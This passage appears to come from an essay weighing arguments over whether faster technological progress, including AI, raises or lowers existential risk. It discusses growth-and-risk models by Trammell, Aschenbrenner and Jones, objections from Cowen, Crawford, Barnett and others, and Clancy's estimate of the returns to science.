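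Stanford economist Chad Jones effectively sets ζ to 1 in two models, one from 2016 and one about AI from 2024. In the earlier model, he compares research to Russian roulette. Each new technology is one pull of the trigger, so the risk depends on how many technologies are developed, not how quickly. If γ is greater than 1, Jones's planner develops technology to a certain level and then stops.

Jones thus starts from the same idea, that rich people have more to lose, and reaches a very different policy. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, takes the 2024 model as a case for caution, since even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. The exception is AI that helps people live longer, because the years gained directly offset the risk of losing years to extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also draws a cautious lesson from Jones's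 2016 model and Aschenbrenner's early one. If societies care more about safety as they get richer, safety may deserve more weight than faster growth.

A policy response can make faster development safer even under transition risk. Once the planner has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1). With the simulation's values for β and γ, this raises the threshold from 1 to 5. But the result relies on one safety measure covering many dangerous projects. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. The authors say their formula overemphasises such savings, and they expect that other plausible models would not favour acceleration.

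### The safest pace

The 2024 version is mainly about whether acceleration lowers risk. In their December revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put more emphasis on which rate of technological growth minimises risk. They criticise earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, and conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

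A passage from the revision, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains why the safest rate can also have an upper limit. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, faster growth reduces state risk but increases transition risk. The safest rate is the one at which the two effects balance, and it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose ζ is 2, and moving up one level of technology at the present pace adds 0.4% of state risk and 0.1% of transition risk, for a total of 0.5%. At twice the pace, each contributes 0.2% and the total falls to 0.4%. At four times the pace, state risk falls to 0.1% but transition risk rises to 0.4%, so the total is back to 0.5%. The safest pace is twice the present one. If the two starting figures were swapped, the safest pace would be half the present one.

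So a positive safest rate of growth rules out stopping, but it doesn't show that the world should speed up. That depends on whether growth is now above or below the safest rate, which in turn depends on how much of today's danger is state risk and how steeply transition risk rises with speed.

### Where the optimistic result could fail

The state-risk result requires everything that affects safety to advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, so faster technological progress raises risk. The hazard rate is *A* divided by (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time in years. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and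 the chance of survival is zero.

Delaying AI development can raise the risk of catastrophe if people waste the extra time, but can greatly lower it if they use that time to make later development safer. In a scenario from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and half of the cumulative risk is state risk. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything more about safety, the state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. But Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, reaching each milestone at most a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even with safety research less productive than in the main scenario. These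 figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements.

The planner is another weak point in the model. When Aschenbrenner's early draft appeared on the EA Forum, Carl Shulman objected that it treated policy on existential risk as a collective decision by the whole world to maximise welfare. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the post announcing the draft, called this criticism persuasive. Competing countries may take risks they would reject if they decided together, however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of faster growth. They also stress that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth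 reduces risk in their model.

Philosopher David Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's high risk is temporary, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, consuming less might do little to reduce them.

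Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this objection because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. It does answer the objection as stated. But they still assume that β is greater than α, so that giving up consumption can always more than offset the danger of new technology. If this assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero. Someone who doubts that money can buy enough protection against engineered pandemics, for example, has little reason to accept the assumption.

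In the model, permanent safety also depends on endless growth, the kind that Ord says hides the problem. With the simulation's values, even technology that grew as the cube of time would be too slow, because the hazard rate would not fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If technology levelled off, as Christiano expects progress to do, the hazard rate would stop falling and catastrophe would eventually be certain, though the plateau might last a very long time if the hazard rate was low by then.

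### A longer future instead of a better one

Ord allows that progress might lengthen humanity's future, and says he would be delighted if someone could show that it does. But he considers this a different argument from the usual one that progress makes lives better, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it separately.

Ord also doubts that protection from natural disasters is enough to make faster progress lower existential risk overall. Humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries, and typical mammal species last about 10,000 centuries, so he puts natural extinction risk below one in 1,000 per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a tighter upper bound of one in 870,000 per year. Progress seems to be creating much larger risks than these.

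In the million-year example, gaining complete protection from natural extinction a year sooner would be worth at most about 10 on the tighter estimate. That is more than the 1 lost by skipping a year, so natural risk could just about justify an advancement if nothing else changed. But an increase in human-made risk of little more than one in a million would cancel the benefit. Ord's point about asteroids and volcanoes doesn't affect Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, because in their model faster progress helps humanity escape human-made danger rather than natural risk.

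## Objections from progress studies and growth advocates

Ord hoped that someone would close the gap in the case for progress, but few of its advocates have replied to him directly. When a user of the progress movement's online forum asked for a good response to the essay, they received two comments and one answer, which recommended Aschenbrenner's work on growth and risk. More substantial replies appeared in the comments under the essay and in *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post that accepts Ord's framework but still argues for faster progress.

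Most other objections come from an older debate about whether growth or safety should come first. They weren't responses to Ord, and some concern how valuable faster progress is, not whether it is good.

### Counting later value for less

One forum commenter's first reaction was that Ord seemed to assume a zero discount rate. With pure time preference, an advancement can be worthwhile even if it brings humanity's end forward, because the gains come before the loss. In the five-year example, the advancement adds one unit in each of the first four years and removes five units in the fifth. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, the gains are worth 3.44 and the loss only 3.28. The break-even discount rate is about 8.4% a year. Much lower rates are enough if humanity has a long future. At 1% a year, a year of life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 as much as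 one today.

Ord replies that if later lives are discounted, the case for progress would rest on impatience, or "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". This doesn't refute anyone who sincerely believes that later lives matter less. But *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* points out that such a person should say so openly and admit that faster progress might harm future people more than it helps them. The forum thread ends with a request for the best argument for discounting value itself.

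The thread's one answer suggested a small discount for another reason: humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits. That is reasonable, but such a discount is a hazard rate, so anyone who uses it still has to answer Ord's question of whether faster progress would change that rate.

### Cowen's short horizon

Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* argues for giving more weight to the long term, so he can't appeal to impatience. But in a lecture at Stanford, which the Mercatus Center's *Is Economic Growth a Moral Imperative?* dates to 5 November 2019, he guessed that advanced civilisation would last only another 600 or 700 years. On that horizon, a higher growth rate is worth a great deal, and safety doesn't override everything else.

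In a 2020 podcast interview titled *Tyler Cowen*, Patel asked Cowen to restate the argument. Cowen hardly remembered the lecture, but recalled the figure as 700 or 800 years and called it half joking and half serious. In a Lex Fridman Podcast episode also titled *Tyler Cowen*, he described even that figure as generous.

The time horizon matters because growth compounds. An economy that grows at 3% a year for 500 years ends up about 130 times as large as one that grows at 2%. But over millions of years, today's growth rate matters much less, because exponential growth would stop early in that period. Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a summary of a session with Cowen, accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales.

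Cowen therefore needs to be very confident that the future is short. Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021) reprints an objection along these lines from the blog Applied Divinity Studies. Suppose humanity is equally likely to last 100 years, 1,000 years or a million years. The million-year case accounts for 99.9% of the expected years. Even with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting a million, the longer case contributes 10,000 expected years and the shorter one 990. The chance of lasting a million years would have to fall to about 0.1% for the two cases to contribute equally.

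Cowen distrusts reasoning in which a small chance of a vast future outweighs everything else, and he compares it to Pascal's wager. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (Cato Unbound, 2019), he says that he doesn't want to maximise the expected value of civilisation and would put special weight on avoiding extinction. He would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the galaxy and a 49% chance of losing it, although its expected value is positive. But someone this averse to extinction has more reason than most to ask whether progress brings it closer.

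A short horizon also doesn't settle whether advancing progress is good. Cowen expects civilisation to end in war, because even a small yearly chance of a major war adds up over centuries. If that chance were fixed at about one in 700 a year whatever happened to technology, the end would be exogenous and faster progress would be good. But Cowen also asks what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. If cheap weapons will end civilisation, faster progress makes the end come sooner.

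Cowen thinks growth and safety seldom conflict in practice, since better institutions promote both. That may well be true of institutions, but it supports only institutional progress, which Ord already accepts.

### Whether anyone can predict the far future

Jason Crawford, a prominent writer in the progress movement, wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years, so he doesn't share Cowen's shorter time horizon. He doubts our ability to predict the future. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is an email debate between Collier and Crawford about the differences between their movements, written for the magazine *Asterisk*. In it, Crawford described a common reaction to longtermism among progress advocates: "You have absolutely no idea what the long-term future holds". They often refuse to give probabilities when there are too many unknowns.

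Clara Collier, who comes from effective altruism but isn't a longtermist, agreed with him about the next million years but not about the next few decades. She wrote that people who argue that AI is dangerous are extrapolating from systems that already exist, and that calling those dangers unknowable is a very strong claim.

Ignorance about the far future doesn't strengthen the case for faster progress. If nobody can know how humanity will end, advocates can still point to the benefits of faster progress over the next few decades, but they can't claim that those benefits will last.

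Vasco Grilo, commenting on Ord's essay, made the stronger claim that the effects of present actions fade to almost nothing within a few centuries. If this were true of an advancement, the case for progress would still hold. A world that got a year ahead and then gradually returned to its original schedule would also end on its original date, so people would have a better few centuries without losing anything later.

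Ord asked what would make the effect of advancing progress fade. Nothing external fixes the quality of life in the year 3000, so a world that reaches each stage a year early should stay a year ahead. Another commenter suggested that progress might someday have to wait for an outside event, such as the explosion of a particular star, in which case a civilisation that was ahead of schedule would wait longer.

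Grilo also doubted that any action could noticeably change the risk of extinction, which he put at about one in ten million over the next ten years. When another commenter objected that extinction would obviously have lasting effects, Grilo responded by citing this low estimate. His disagreement with Ord is therefore partly about how likely humanity is to destroy itself.

### Barnett's case for accelerating AI

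Matthew Barnett argues that because the far future is unpredictable, we should develop AI faster. He was responding to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, not to Ord, but his argument is an example of a case for progress that doesn't depend on the far future.

Barnett observes that people rarely justify policy by its effects over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and nobody would start a catastrophic war for its supposed benefits a billion years later. He sees no reason to treat AI differently, so he looks mainly at what it could do for people alive today, especially through medicine and economic growth.

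The usual reply is that extinction is a special case because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Bostrom argues that the number is far more than 10²³. Barnett answers that an asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own and could spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died but would leave most of the long-term future intact.

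Barnett weighs the lives of the eight billion people alive today against the lives that faster AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime from diseases and ageing that AI might have cured. On his figures, a one-year delay would result in up to 100 million deaths, so counting deaths alone, it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.25 percentage points.

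Barnett thinks a delay would achieve much less than that. He believes the risk is very low, and that technologies such as cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that arose. He sees the same process in AI models, which have become more reliable at following instructions and safety guidelines.

The replacement step is the weakest. It removes the astronomical stakes only if an AI civilisation would almost certainly be about as valuable as a human one. Someone 90% sure of this would still face a 10% chance of losing 10²³ lives' worth of value, or 10²² in expectation. Barnett thinks it is confused to deny that computers can be conscious, but conscious AI systems could still build a terrible civilisation. In being confident that they wouldn't, he also makes a prediction about the very far future, which he says nobody can do.

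He also argues that a delay would have to durably improve the far future, not merely postpone the handover to AI. It is fair to ask people who want a delay to show that it would. But if a delay did prevent extinction, the human race would still exist afterwards, and that is much easier to predict than the effects of a housing policy.

Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Barnett's evidence from today's models doesn't solve this problem, because it comes mostly from ordinary use of systems that can't yet kill everyone.

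For someone who cares only about people now alive, an end to humanity centuries away is irrelevant, and so is Ord's distinction between endogenous and exogenous ends. Faster progress is then good unless it brings a catastrophe into the lifetimes of people now alive. This position is coherent but depends on a contested view in population ethics.

### Societies that stop advancing

Many progress advocates think the realistic alternative to progress is decline. One commenter on Ord's essay compared society to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. On this view, institutions decay and populations shrink, and a society that doesn't advance may start to fall apart within decades or centuries. It would then be more vulnerable to natural disasters and to its own weapons.

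In a discussion with Collier, Crawford says he thinks effective altruists worry too little about losing progress because they treat it as almost unstoppable. He notes that most inventive periods in history were brief and died out, and that the Industrial Revolution was the first to keep going and accelerate. He also thinks technological and economic progress has slowed over the past fifty years or so, partly because much of the public no longer values it.

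Ord finds it plausible that the world is more stable when the economy grows steadily by 3% to 5% a year. But then speeding up growth would be good at 2% and possibly bad at 5%. Advocates might also have to admit that progress shortens humanity's future and that people need it anyway to avoid collapse. The commenter conceded much of this, saying the argument shows only that progress is better than no progress.

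An advancement in Ord's sense also leaves the later pace of progress unchanged. A society that jumps ahead by a year and then continues as before is no less likely to stagnate, so the objection supports maintaining the pace of progress rather than making a one-time jump.

Still, even a small effect on stability could outweigh the loss in Ord's endogenous case. In the million-year example, bringing everything forward by a year reduces value by 1, while lowering the chance of permanent collapse by one millionth of the chance of survival increases it by 9. Anyone who can show that faster growth makes collapse even slightly less likely therefore has a good reply to Ord. But they would also have to show that it doesn't raise other risks by as much, and growth would then have to compete with more direct ways of making society stable.

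### Whether kinds of progress can be separated

Ord suggests differential progress as a way out, but some critics say that people can't advance one kind of progress without the others. One commenter argued that economic growth, peace, democracy and egalitarian values reinforce each other, so they have to advance together. Another reported the view that steering technology is even harder than planning an economy, because planners lack the knowledge that is spread among millions of people.

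Beneficial technologies are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that attempts to separate military science from the rest worked for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. Barnett sees the same problem within AI. He thinks general-purpose AI agents will speed up medicine far more than specialised biological tools will, and that the abilities that make these agents useful also make them dangerous.

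Crawford takes a middle position in his exchange with Collier. He agrees that people can and should steer technology, but he hears people advocate this much more than they analyze what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he says, the idea easily turns into a general demand to slow down. Collier answered with examples from biotechnology that involve building new tools without stopping other work. Researchers are working on safer DNA synthesis machines, systems that detect viruses in wastewater, and germicidal ultraviolet light.

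The opposite objection is that all progress is differential. A commenter argued that nobody can advance science, the economy and moral norms together, so uniform advancement never happens. Ord replied that the uniform case still matters because it shows how bad the remaining parts of progress could be once the beneficial ones are removed.

The two complaints can't both be entirely right, and Ord's question still needs an answer under either one. If the different kinds of progress can't be advanced separately, his uniform advancement describes the effect of faster progress well, and it matters a great deal how humanity ends. If every project advances only some kinds of progress, a project's supporters have to ask how it affects the risk of extinction. Collier's examples suggest that question is sometimes easy to answer, but it is much harder for basic research or general economic growth.

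### Betting on an exogenous end

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts that nobody knows how humanity will end, but argues that people should act as if the end will be exogenous. A civilisation that destroys itself probably hasn't spread far through space, since destroying people on many planets at once is hard. It is probably also badly governed, and it ends early, which suggests that it achieves relatively little. If both kinds of end are equally likely, and most of the value lies in futures with an exogenous end, people should do what works best in those futures, which is to speed up progress.

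The conclusion may be right, but the argument should compare the value of a present year with that of a final year, not the total value of each future. The break-even chance is the first divided by the second. A future could be worth ten times as much as another simply because it lasts ten times as long, and if its final year were no better than the present one, an advancement would gain nothing.

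As a counterexample to its own argument, the blog post says people should slow down if endogenous ends are 15 times as likely as exogenous ones and futures with exogenous ends are 10 times as valuable. The chance of an exogenous end is then one in 16, or 6.25%. If "10 times as valuable" means that the final year is worth 10 present years, the break-even chance is 10%, so advancing progress has an expected loss of 0.375 present years. But if the final year were worth 100 present years, the break-even chance would be 1%, and advancing progress would have an expected gain of 5.25 present years.

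The argument is strongest for a civilisation that keeps expanding until an external event stops it, because its last year could be worth millions of present ones. Even then, it depends on faster progress not raising the chance of an end caused by the civilisation's own activity. The post acknowledges that it might, since people who hurry tend to be careless.

### If the present does more harm than good

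The break-even chance also assumes that a present year has positive value. One commenter on Ord's essay questioned this because of factory farming. If the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, it would be better to skip the present.

If the present year has negative value, the result for an endogenous end is reversed. If the five years in Ord's example were worth −1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they would add up to 13, and skipping the first would raise the total to 14. The argument is less clear if the end is exogenous, because it matters whether the final year would be better than the present one. The commenter also noted that progress might increase the demand for meat before it produces good alternatives.

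Ord called this an interesting and unusual argument that could well be correct. But few progress advocates would want to use it, since they usually begin by saying how good life has become. According to Foresight Institute, Cowen's framework also handles animals badly, because the interests of animals and humans aren't correlated in any simple way.

### Clancy's attempt to measure the trade-off

Two months before Ord's essay appeared, Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an estimate of whether faster science does more good than harm. Clancy compares the world as it is with a world in which science stops for one year. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy, but it also delays small groups' ability to engineer deadly new viruses by a year. He expects them to gain this ability around 2037 or 2038.

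He introduces the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year in the dangerous period exposes both to an added risk of death, *d*, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through health. The child gains nothing, because discoveries take decades to spread around the world. The expected losses and gains are equal when *d* is about 0.2% a year.

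Clancy's full model covers everyone. To account for the unpredictability that Crawford and Barnett emphasise, it assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide. With a realistic model of health, the break-even risk is about 0.13% a year, somewhat more than the share of the world's population that died because of Covid-19 in 2021.

He estimates the actual risk using a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 people with strong forecasting records and 14 biosecurity experts debated the relevant questions.

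| | Skilled forecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times | 48 times |
| Risk of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the later future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 present years | About 95 present years |

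The first two rows strongly favour science because both risk estimates are far below 0.13%. But the return on science in the second row leaves out extinction. The last row includes extinction, and expresses the value of the future after today's trends end as a number of years of the present world's welfare. A simpler model of health raises the two thresholds to about 91,000 and 470 years.

Clancy leans towards the skilled forecasters, by whose estimates faster science is beneficial unless the future is worth tens of thousands of present years. But longtermists often think it is worth far more. In the million-year example, the future is worth nine million present years, about a hundred times the highest of these thresholds. Someone who expected such a future would want science to pause, even if they accepted the lower estimate of the risk.

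This result depends heavily on an assumption about timing. In the main model, science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, so every year of progress adds a year of danger. Clancy also considers whether science could make the period safer or shorter, and both groups of forecasters expect the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050. If a year of science also brought the end forward by a year, humanity would spend no extra time in danger, and the argument for a pause would no longer hold.
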